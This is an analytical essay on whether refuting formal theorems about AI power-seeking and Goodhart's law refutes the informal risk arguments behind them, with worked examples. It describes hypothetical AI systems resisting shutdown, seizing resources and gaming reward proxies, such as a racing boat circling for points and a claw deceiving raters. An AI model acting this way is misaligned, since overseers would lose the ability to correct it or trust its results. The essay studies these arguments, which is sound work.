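# Whether refuting a formal version of an AI risk argument refutes the argument

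## Informal arguments, formal versions and what a refutation can reach

Some researchers hold that advanced AI could do great harm without anyone intending it. They first made the case in ordinary prose, using thought experiments about chess robots and paperclip factories and ideas borrowed from economics. From the mid-2010s, several of them turned parts of it into mathematics. They defined an agent and its environment, stated assumptions, and proved that such agents tend to gather resources or keep their options open. Others proved that a measurable target can stop tracking what it was meant to represent once something optimizes it hard enough. Critics answered that actual AI systems, which are built with machine learning, do not meet the assumptions. The dispute is mainly about what this objection implies for the worry that prompted the mathematics, and less about whether the objection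 is correct.

### The two worries

The worry about instrumental convergence is that a capable agent has a reason to preserve itself, keep its goal and acquire resources, whatever its builders made it for, because doing so makes almost any goal easier to reach. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) claimed that such "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His stock example, from the conference transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess robot. It can't play chess without power, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets people unplug it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent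 agents will probably pursue them. The danger is that this pursuit can conflict with human interests, since people need the same matter and energy and may also want to switch the system off. Bostrom added that the effort may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or that faces rivals of similar strength.

The other worry comes from Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) extend the point to any goal and any measure that stands in for it, and distinguish four ways the two can diverge. Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky error. Extreme scores may occur only in conditions where the old relation no longer holds. The intervention itself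 may break the causal link between measure and goal, or another party may game the measure. The damage depends on how much power goes into optimizing the measure, so Manheim and Garrabrant consider AI a critical case. In their simplest model, where the only problem is lucky error, choosing high scorers still gives better results than not choosing, though worse than the scores suggest. People worried about AI fear a worse outcome, in which optimizing the measure harder stops helping or does harm. Omohundro also gave an early example of this. If the chess robot's builders tell it to maximize the register that stores its wins, a subroutine can increment the register without playing chess.

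### A boat, its score and its training

The mathematics of both worries takes much of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a way to train a system without spelling out how to do the task. The system tries something and receives a number as feedback, and a training procedure adjusts it so that high numbers become more frequent. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, retell the case of a system trained to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for in-game points, and it steered the boat in circles, collecting points continually, and did not win the race.

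The reward function is the rule that turned events in the game into points. The points were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest possible total under the given reward function. The trained system is whatever the training produced.

Some invented numbers show why a trained system and an optimal policy can differ. Suppose that each turn of the circle earns 1 point, that crossing the finishing line earns 15 points and ends the game, and that points lose 5 per cent of their value with each turn of delay. Circling forever is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 points, and crossing the line at once is worth 15, so the optimal policy is to circle. Training may still produce a boat that heads for the line, because it mostly reinforces what the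 boat has already tried, and a boat that has never circled gets little reinforcement for circling. The optimal policy depends only on the reward function and the rules of the game, while the trained system's behaviour also depends on where training started and what happened during it.

Designers often train the reward function on human ratings. This makes it a proxy for people's approval, which is itself a proxy for good work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites a simulated claw that was supposed to learn to grab a ball. It instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the raters as if it had a grip.

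### Argument, theorem and bridge

A formalized argument has three parts, and refuting one doesn't necessarily refute the others. The informal argument is written in prose, and its premises aren't defined mathematically. The formalization is a model and a theorem meant to express the informal argument or one of its premises. The bridging claim is that what holds in the model also holds for real AI systems. Authors prove the theorem but usually state the bridging claim without proof, often in half a sentence.

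All three parts are explicit in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They begin with the prose arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom, which they find intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Their model divides a universe into regions and gives an agent a utility function that scores the state of each region. The agent always picks the plan with the highest total score, and it is indifferent to one region, which in their application is where the humans live. If that region holds resources that at least make up for those used in taking them, and that let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan includes taking resources there. The bridging claim appears only as a qualification, when they say the model shows the earlier intuitions to be correct "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality".

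Turner, Smith and colleagues also acknowledge the gap in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Their theorem concerns the actions that are optimal under most reward functions. They adopt optimal policies as a reasonable formalization of "highly intelligent agents" and leave extending the result to learned, real-world policies for future work.

A theorem may also capture less of the argument than it appears to. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's wording into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those means. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's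 welfare. The case for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that agents would pursue such means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A proof that power is useful does not establish Goal Pursuit or Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so both still depend on informal argument.

### What follows from a failed assumption

Suppose a critic shows that trained systems violate an assumption of such a theorem, for instance because they do not follow optimal policies. The critic may conclude that the theorem does not apply to trained systems, that it gives the worry no support, that the informal argument fails, or that the worry is answered. Each conclusion after the first is stronger than the one before it and needs an extra premise.

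A critic needs little more than a correct reading of the theorem to show that it does not apply. The assumption in question must be one that the result cannot be proved without.

A critic who says that the theorem gives no support must also rule out less exact ways of connecting it to real systems. Every model idealizes, and a result about perfect agents may hold roughly for good ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no system can literally maximize expected utility in a realistic environment, but they expect that a sufficiently powerful system that approximates it would very likely strip the same region, if it could work out how. They offer no proof of this, but a critic who rejects it must give a reason why the approximation breaks down.

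A formal model can also support an argument even if it doesn't describe any real system. Turner and colleagues wrote partly in reply to the charge that fear of power-seeking machines comes from anthropomorphism, or attributing human urges to things that lack them. Their model contains no human urges and still yields a tendency to seek power, which is relevant to the charge even if no trained system is optimal.

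Most of the logical problems are with the claim that the informal argument fails. These theorems give sufficient conditions. Turner and colleagues, for example, show that certain symmetries in the environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power. If A implies B and A is false, B can still be either true or false. In the invented boat race, the optimal policy circles. Someone who learns that a particular boat's policy is not optimal still does not know whether the boat circles, because many suboptimal policies circle too.

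So the critic needs a further premise, that the informal argument relies on the same condition as the formal version. Sometimes it does, as when Omohundro derived his drives from the expected utility theorem of economics. On this theorem, an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes) or be open to exploitation. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws when this didn't take too many resources, and would come to resemble the rational agent of the textbooks. If trained systems neither are such agents nor tend to become them, this weakens his derivation as well as the formal version.

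Other versions of the argument rest on weaker assumptions. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He doubts that there is any strong general pressure towards perfect coherence, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever exploiter loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs. Omohundro's own *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) makes a still weaker claim, that if the goal is to play good chess and more resources help with chess, then the agent should get more resources. This conditional requires an agent with a goal and some grasp of what serves it, not optimality, so a proof that trained systems are suboptimal does not refute it. Evidence that they have no goals in the relevant sense would be a reason to doubt that it applies to them. Bales and colleagues point out that the convergence thesis assumes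 goals of some kind, and they report a dispute over whether advanced AI needs to have any.

A theorem's assumption can matter to the informal worry when the paper presenting the theorem connects the two. Benson-Tilsen and Soares name two ways of avoiding the danger, one of which is not to build powerful autonomous agents that maximize a utility function or approximate doing so. If a critic showed that trained systems come nowhere near maximizing a utility function, then on those terms the systems would not pose the danger described in the model, though they might still pose related ones.

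The dispute is over whether showing that a theorem's assumptions fail for trained systems answers the worry behind it. That inference also requires that the informal argument fails and that no other route leads to the same harm. Even then, the critic needs either evidence that trained systems behave safely or a reason to think the harm is improbable when there is no good argument for it. Bales and colleagues note another route to harm, which is that people might deliberately give an AI system power-seeking goals. In that case, the problem does not depend on instrumental convergence. With Goodhart's law, a theorem about lucky error leaves open what happens when another party games the measure. Ngo and colleagues defend reasoning about worries that have not yet been formalized. They argue that some of the analysis has to be informal because nobody can formally verify that present neural networks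 will reliably behave as intended, and new properties may surface with little lead time.

Critics need not infer that an informal argument fails because a formal version of it does, and Thorstad does not. He reports that theorists turned to theorems because the informal arguments had persuaded too few people, and he then attacks a leading informal argument and a leading theorem separately. He concludes that these arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that the attention governments now give the risk calls for a correspondingly strong argument. This puts the burden of proof on those who argue for the risk. It may be a reason to lower one's confidence in the risk, but the risk could still be real.

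Supporters of the worry can make the opposite error and read a proved theorem as proof of the worry. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come close to this when they write that their model "validates Omohundro's original intuitions about basic AI drives". In the same discussion, they admit that the model may have little bearing on what particular bounded algorithms, the only kind anyone can run, will find. They also say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who found Omohundro's reasoning obvious. Proving them cannot remove the doubt about real systems, because that doubt was not about the mathematics.

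Even if a theorem about most possible goals applied to real agents, it would describe a future system only if that system's goals were typical. Bales and colleagues observe that human intentions, technical limits and training will probably constrain those goals. Instrumental convergence could then be true but irrelevant to the cases that matter. Bales and colleagues advise reading the arguments for catastrophic risk as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, rather than certain or very likely.

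## The power-seeking theorems and the assumptions that fail

The best-known power-seeking theorem comes from a paper that Alexander Turner and colleagues presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They asked whether optimal behaviour follows regularities, such as avoiding death, that hold across many goals. Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, said on the podcast AXRP that he hoped this work would add to the case for AI risk. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect that a system with a proxy goal will do worse than its designers wanted. He did not think it explained why the outcome should be so bad that everyone dies, and he saw power-seeking as a large part of the answer.

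### States, visits and POWER

The model is a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Turner and colleagues hold the rule fixed and vary the reward function, which here assigns each state a number that the agent collects at every time step it spends there. The value of a reward is multiplied by a discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

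A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent starts with a choice between two actions. One puts it in a shutdown state, where it stays forever. The other takes it into a room with two positions, A and B. It enters at A, and from then on it can stay where it is or move to the other position.

A visit distribution lists how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. If γ is 0.9, shutting down gives one visit to the fork and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 visits to the shutdown state. Entering the room and moving on to B gives one visit to the fork, 0.9 visits to A and 8.1 visits to B. A policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward of its state. With rewards of 2 for shutdown, 1 for A, 3 for B and nothing for the fork, shutting down has a value of 18 and heading for B has a value of 0.9 + 24.3 = 25.2. The agent's options at a state are the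 visit distributions it can produce from there. Some of them, such as the one produced by pacing between A and B forever, are not the single best choice under any reward function, so the proofs can leave them out.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write POWER, averages how well the agent could do from a state s across many reward functions R:

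POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same draw forever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent at A can choose the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues report the same values for the shutdown state and the freest state in their slightly larger example. Their example also has a state from which the agent can visit a neighbouring state but not stay there. For a perfectly patient agent, the POWER of the state it visits from is 7/12, between the other two values.

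### Counting permutations

POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the average includes just one reward function, and it rewards only shutdown, then shutdown has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a sense in which one option is better for "most" reward functions that didn't depend on which ones a reader considers likely. They compare the permutations of each reward function, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the action as favour the alternative.

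In the small world the agent leaves the fork whatever it does, so only three states matter. Three distinct values can go to three states in six ways:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room, stay at A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room, stay at A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room, move to B |
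| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room, move to B |

Four of the six assignments favour the room. Swapping the values of shutdown and A shows why at least as many assignments must favour the room as favour shutdown. The swap turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth, so every assignment that favours shutdown is paired with one that favours the room. The remaining two assignments, which give B the highest value, also favour the room. The paper's proofs generalize this swap.

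The room example can also produce a tie. When γ is below 0.5, the agent in the fifth row is too impatient to pass through A, which is worth 1, to reach B. It prefers to shut down, so three agents choose shutdown and three avoid it. The theorem's "most" includes ties, since it only requires that at least as many agents avoid shutdown as choose it.

### The two results

The first result holds however patient the agent is. It compares two actions, one of which leaves the agent with every option that the other does, once some pairs of states have swapped labels. The less restrictive action then does at least as well as the other in the count, both for being optimal and for leading to more POWER. Both claims require that the agent have no other way into the parts of the environment where the two actions lead. The claim about POWER also requires that the agent be unable to return to the state where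 it chose after taking the more restrictive action. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to smash the vase straight away, because smashing it strictly reduces what the robot can do later.

The second result is for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the ending matters, meaning the state where they finally settle or the loop of states they keep repeating. If one set of endings contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither shares states with the remaining endings, then most reward functions favour finishing in the larger set. So these agents tend not to finish in any given single state. A robot may pass through the middle of a room, but it will probably not stay there for good. Shutdown has no exit, so agents that tend to finish elsewhere also tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

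Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement and discarding the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops on a screen that shows the final position. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the usual score.

Optimal agents do not always go where they have the most power. Turner's blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an early correction to his claims, describes a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school leaves more options open, but for most ways of valuing the careers it is a detour. In a similar abstract case in the 2021 paper, the action with more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal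 with a probability of only 1/3.

### What the authors claimed

Turner and colleagues sometimes draw strong conclusions. They imagine an agent that maximizes average reward and starts to misbehave, and write that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also expect their key conclusions to hold beyond optimal policies in finite processes.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". The agent in its model sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy, whereas in most real tasks an agent sees only part of its surroundings, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The paper extrapolates from its theorems to conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but it does not yet explain formally whether,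 when or why agents that seek POWER would disempower other agents. Its model contains only one agent, so it cannot represent one agent taking power from another. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Turner that someone who invents the computer and sells it to others adds to everybody's power. Turner replied that he had no formal answer for such cases, though he expected that in a competitive world most straightforward ways of gaining power would take it from people. He also said that the paper by itself should not be "a significant update for real world AI risk", because it assumes optimal policies and full observation.

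### Optimality

The assumption critics mention most often is that systems follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues concede that trained systems do not, and they show in an appendix that this can reverse the model's conclusion. They start from an oddity in their definition of power. Some policy consists of choosing the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that anyone has the power to win the lottery.

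They then describe an agent at a junction. If it goes left, half of its next actions lead to one final state and half to another. If it goes right, there are three final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. Going right scores higher on the POWER measure, by 3/4 to 2/3 with uniform random rewards. But an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find the two rare actions, so it can do more by going left, where it can reach two final states in practice instead of one.

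This makes the theorem a worse guide to trained systems but leaves the informal thesis intact. The learner at the junction still does best to go where it can achieve more, but that is not where the optimal agent can achieve more.

Assuming that an agent is optimal can even hide a reason for it to seek power. Filan raised the thought experiment of a machine that has to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and takes over computers to do it. An optimal policy doesn't need more computers, because it just writes down the right digits. Extra hardware helps only an agent that doesn't already know them. Turner attributed the problem to models that leave out an agent's reasoning about its own thinking, not to optimality itself. He said that results for a wide range of suboptimal decision procedures were on the way, and these are among the attempts to repair the theorem.

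### Reward as the agent's goal

The theorem treats the reward function as what the agent pursues. Turner later rejected this as a picture of trained systems. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes reward as updating a system's "cognition", the computations that produce its behaviour. He argues that an AI will not try to seize the button that delivers its reward if training has never reinforced thoughts about getting hold of it. He adds that if reward always became the learner's goal, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict.

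Some learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy for their reward function, but only under stated conditions. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates a table with an estimated value for every state. Such a table is feasible for a small game but not for the world.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post presenting the theorem. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). He also called its picture of reward "cripplingly unrealistic".

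Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint in the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, as part of what he calls the wise fool problem. Theorists assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, then model its mind with simple reinforcement learning. Even if a developer trains a system on a simple reward, what it learns to pursue internally may be far more complex.

This objection is serious for the theorem. A count of reward functions can serve as a count of agents only if different reward functions reliably produce agents with correspondingly different goals, and the paper does not prove that they do. The objection also applies to one informal worry, that a system trained on reward will try to take control of its reward. It does not apply to instrumental convergence as Bostrom words it, because his thesis concerns final goals, wherever they come from. If training gives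 a system a goal, survival may serve it whether or not that goal is reward.

### Symmetry over rewards

Counting permutations gives each of them equal weight. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice, and they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that good reward functions may be hard to specify. This is plausible, but it is an informal claim about engineering, and the count is not evidence for it.

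The result also depends on what the rewards are assigned to. In the AXRP interview, Turner discussed goals that score the agent's entire history of actions and observations instead of its current state. At least where chance plays no part, as many of these goals favour any one action as any other, so the tendency to seek power disappears. He also mentioned goals that depend on a few features of a state, such as its temperature or the number of widgets in it (invented examples). Permuting such a goal may produce one that no longer depends on those features, and the argument may then fail.

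This problem also affects the informal thesis. Someone who argues in prose from "most possible goals" must also say which goals count as possible and how likely each is, and whether the claim holds depends on that choice. Omohundro's chess robot argument avoids the problem because it starts with a goal the robot has.

### Chance, cycles and end screens

The environment needs symmetries too. Turner told AXRP that the first result has "a pretty delicate graphical requirement", because one part of the environment must fit exactly inside another. The paper describes the symmetries this result needs as hard to satisfy and presents the second result as more widely applicable.

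Readers have objected in online comments that the theorems generally do not apply where chance plays a part, or where the environment contains cycles (routes back to an earlier state). The paper partly supports this objection. Its theorems cover random transitions by definition, but relabelling can only move probabilities between states, not change their values. If one action leads to a long-run split of 90 to 10 between two states and another to a split of 89 to 11, no relabelling turns one split into the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the second result's condition hard to meet.

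The objection about cycles is too broad. Both rooms in the paper's main example contain cycles, and the example meets the conditions. The problem is actions that the agent can undo. The first result's claim about POWER requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after the restrictive action. The second result has no such requirement, but it concerns where agents end up. Every ending is still available after a step the agent can undo, so the result gives no reason to expect one such step over another. Turner and colleagues therefore apply the second result to forks in the road, which they think are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

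The comments also mention cycles of different lengths. Suppose one action leads to a loop of three states and another to a thousand separate resting places. No relabelling turns the loop into a resting place, so the condition fails. The conclusion is still true, because the condition is sufficient for it but not necessary. In the loop, the agent's reward is the average of the three states' rewards. If three of the resting places swap rewards with the loop, the agent can settle on the largest of the three, which is at least as good as their average. Every permutation that favours the loop can therefore be paired with one that favours the resting places.

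Filan raised a more awkward case, in which Pac-Man ends on the same "game over" screen whatever has happened, so the thousands of endings collapse into one. Turner agreed that agents that maximize average reward would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. Filan said he would not expect smart agents to behave like that, and Turner accepted that such perfectly far-sighted agents are a poor model here. Turner would instead look at agents that care a good deal about the future but still discount it. He also suspected that environments with nearly the right symmetry would yield slightly weaker versions of the result, but had no proof.

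None of these limits contradicts the prose argument, which does not involve graphs or end screens, but they reduce what the model can add to it. When the wording of a screen determines whether an agent prefers to live, the result depends at least as much on how the modeller has divided the world into states as on what the agent wants.

### Thorstad's three objections

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad sets optimality aside and asks what the theorem would show about catastrophe if its assumptions held. He argues that it would establish the wrong claim, a problem he calls premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem most naturally supports the claim that an agent already pursuing such a goal would resist people who tried to switch it off. That answers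 the objection that people could simply shut the agent down, but it gives no reason to think that agents would have such goals in the first place.

The conjecture about resources would come closer, and Thorstad considers two ways to support it. The first is that an agent might need resources to keep its options open. But as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, disempowering people can also close off options, since it may leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that agents in the model seek POWER. But POWER is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In his working paper, Thorstad adds that an agent that regards shutdown as best can seek power in this sense by shutting itself down.

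Turner had granted part of this in the AXRP interview, where he said that power-seeking is not bad in itself and that an agent might use its power benevolently. He thought most cases would still be catastrophic, because relatively few possible motives would lead an agent to use its power to benefit people. This argument relies on counting possible motives, so it depends on the same assumption about which motives are likely.

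Premise shifting applies to Bostrom's informal thesis as much as to the theorem, because its wording leaves the same gap. This does not show that the conclusion is false.

Thorstad's Dreamland case challenges the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between freely but never leave. If three such sleep states replace shutdown in the small world, they and the two positions in the room make five states, to which five distinct values can be assigned in 120 ways. The highest value falls on a sleep state in 72 of these and on a position in the room in 48. By the theorem's reasoning, a patient agent therefore tends to go to sleep and stay asleep.

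A defender of the theorem can accept this, but then the danger is easily remedied by giving agents a large enough Dreamland. In Thorstad's terms, the threat then lacks durability. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see how similar the sleep states are and value them equally. If all three have the same value, the comparison is again between one option and two, and the count favors the room by four to two. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But it relies on a judgement about what agents value, and once that judgement is allowed, the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of whether agents will avoid it.

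Dreamland is a strong objection to the theorem but hardly affects the informal thesis. Omohundro's chess robot can't play chess while it is counting sheep, just as it can't while it is off, and adding more kinds of sheep doesn't change that. Under the informal argument, the robot would refuse to enter Dreamland, but under the theorem's counting argument, it would tend to enter. This suggests that the theorem does not capture the reason Omohundro gave.

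The remaining objection is that permutations of an agent's values don't motivate the agent. Thorstad imagines an agent that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to anything else, so it will shut itself down. Some permutations of its values would send it into one room or another, but it acts on the values it has. Turner and colleagues stress that the theorem applies to a single known reward function, but in that case it only counts the function's permutations and doesn't predict what an agent with that function will do.

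The count could still matter if the agent might easily have had one of the other value functions, for instance after slightly different training. Thorstad denies that this follows. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have had the permuted values, −100 for helping and 1 for robbing. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime. He argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

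This objection also applies to any prose argument that infers what a trained system will probably want from the number of goals it could have had. It does not apply to the conditional claim that a system whose goal requires time and resources has a reason to keep running and acquire them. It also does not show that training will reliably avoid such goals. Thorstad is confident that it will because of what he expects of capable learners in reasonably well-chosen training environments, and as he notes, Turner and colleagues do not model value learning or training environments.

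## Goodhart theorems and the assumptions that fail

Unlike the power-seeking theorems, the theorems about proxies have differing conclusions. Some give conditions under which optimizing a flawed measure does unlimited harm, and others give conditions under which it continues to bring benefits. Showing that an assumption fails for trained systems may therefore remove a reason for alarm or a reason for comfort, depending on the theorem.

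### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who delegates work to a robot. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person wants more of each. A cost function limits which states are possible. It rises with every attribute, so at that limit, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot has a proxy for what the person wants, which depends on some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot changes the world in any way the limit allows until the proxy is as high as possible.

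Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers use only revenue and engagement as the proxy.

Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, which is revenue plus engagement, the total can climb to 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the proxy is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is now 14.1, less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same rise and fall,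 and in their version it happens whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

The omitted attributes end at their minimum because the robot could otherwise score higher by cutting one of them slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that it may not be a bad outcome.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition, compactness, is roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. If it holds, the robot will push value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

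The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates this in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Value is happiness x plus beauty y, where neither can fall below zero and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A robot that maximizes happiness alone, as a proxy for value, ends with no beauty and a happiness of about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −100, the robot would push it that low, because beauty has no weight in the proxy. Happiness would rise only to 4.32, and total value would drop to about −96.

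### Whether the attributes can vary freely

One critic, in an online reply, disputes the assumption that the robot can vary each attribute separately. Many things people value occur together in the states that are easy to reach. For example, a recommender that makes its users miserable may lose them and the ad revenue they bring. The critic prefers to model an agent as choosing actions that each affect many attributes at once. In that model, it takes a capable system to separate the attributes, and a more capable one if the proxy already covers most of them. At any given level of capability, an imperfect proxy still delivers roughly what people want if its error is small enough.

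This critic does not claim to have answered the worry. The margin shrinks as systems become more capable, but those systems may also get better at learning what people value. The critic therefore replaces the theorem's definite verdict with a race between capability and value learning. The critic does not find it obvious which will win by default, and nobody can settle by proof which will progress faster.

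A commenter on that reply objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to prove that Goodhart's law is a problem and picked a setting where it would be one, instead of picking a setting and then finding out whether it was. If value and cost both rise with every attribute, trade-offs are built into the assumptions. The commenter still thinks the paper is good as a metaphor that formalizes some intuitions.

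This is a fair point about how much evidence the model provides. But the robot can raise every attribute at once while resources are left over, so another reader goes too far in adding that the model rules this out. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and the robot reaches that limit because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it optimizes completely. A trained system may stop far short of that limit. The power-seeking theorem has the same weakness, since it assumes optimal policies.

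The bad result also assumes that the person sets the proxy once and never changes it. In the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove better results for other arrangements. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, a suitably built proxy rises only when true value does. If the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, the outcome depends on how the robot behaves between updates. A robot that might destroy well-being for slightly more revenue is best switched off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most guarantees improvement for a while, and the person can then update it. The robot must not hinder these updates, so this solution fails if instrumental convergence gives it a reason to resist them.

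Neth doubts that people could make such updates. They would have to measure every attribute at some point, and also how much each currently contributes to true value. If they could do that, it is not clear why they would need a proxy.

### A critic who repairs the condition

Neth keeps the model but rejects compactness as both too strong and too weak. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that optimization makes anything worse. In the world of happiness and beauty, where compactness holds, a robot that starts with 3 of each lowers the total from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts with 2 of each raises it from 4 to 4.25, leaving the person better off.

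The compactness assumption is also too strong, because it excludes every value function that limits how bad things can get. Neth passes the sum of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the robot does the same damage as before by that ranking, but compactness no longer holds.

Because the theorem's condition fails for some reasonable values, Neth looks for conditions that better capture the worry and proposes two. Minimal Balance requires that in the best possible states at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Under this condition, a robot that minimizes every omitted feature never reaches a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Complete optimization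 then leaves the world worse than it was.

Neth's example of Actual Balance is a university department that measures research success by counting publications. The department may gain by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, so it assumes less about "true value" than compactness does.

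Neth considers several ways of avoiding the problem, finds serious difficulties with all of them and concludes that the problem is quite robust. His repair makes the worry depend less on a technical condition and more on a judgement about value. Actual Balance already assumes that losing the omitted feature would outweigh any gain elsewhere, which is close to the conclusion it supports. The proof also shows that the robot will drive the feature to its minimum, but this step still assumes that attributes can vary freely, so the online critic's objection applies to Neth's version as much as to the original. Neth notes that the results concern only the long run and don't show how soon the damage starts.

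### Light and heavy tails

Another group of theorems treats the gap between proxy and goal as random error. The proxy score U is the true value V plus an error X. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an output scores 4, its expected true value is 2, because V and X contribute equally to the score on average. The expected true value is always half the score, so it rises as the score rises.

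This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The last column of the table uses a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve in the middle.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, bell-curve error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
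| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

True value reaches 10 in fewer than one in 10²³ outputs, whereas the heavy-tailed error reaches 10 in about one in a thousand. Almost every output that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary output with a huge error. Selecting for a moderately high score raises the average true value, but selecting for extreme scores barely raises it.

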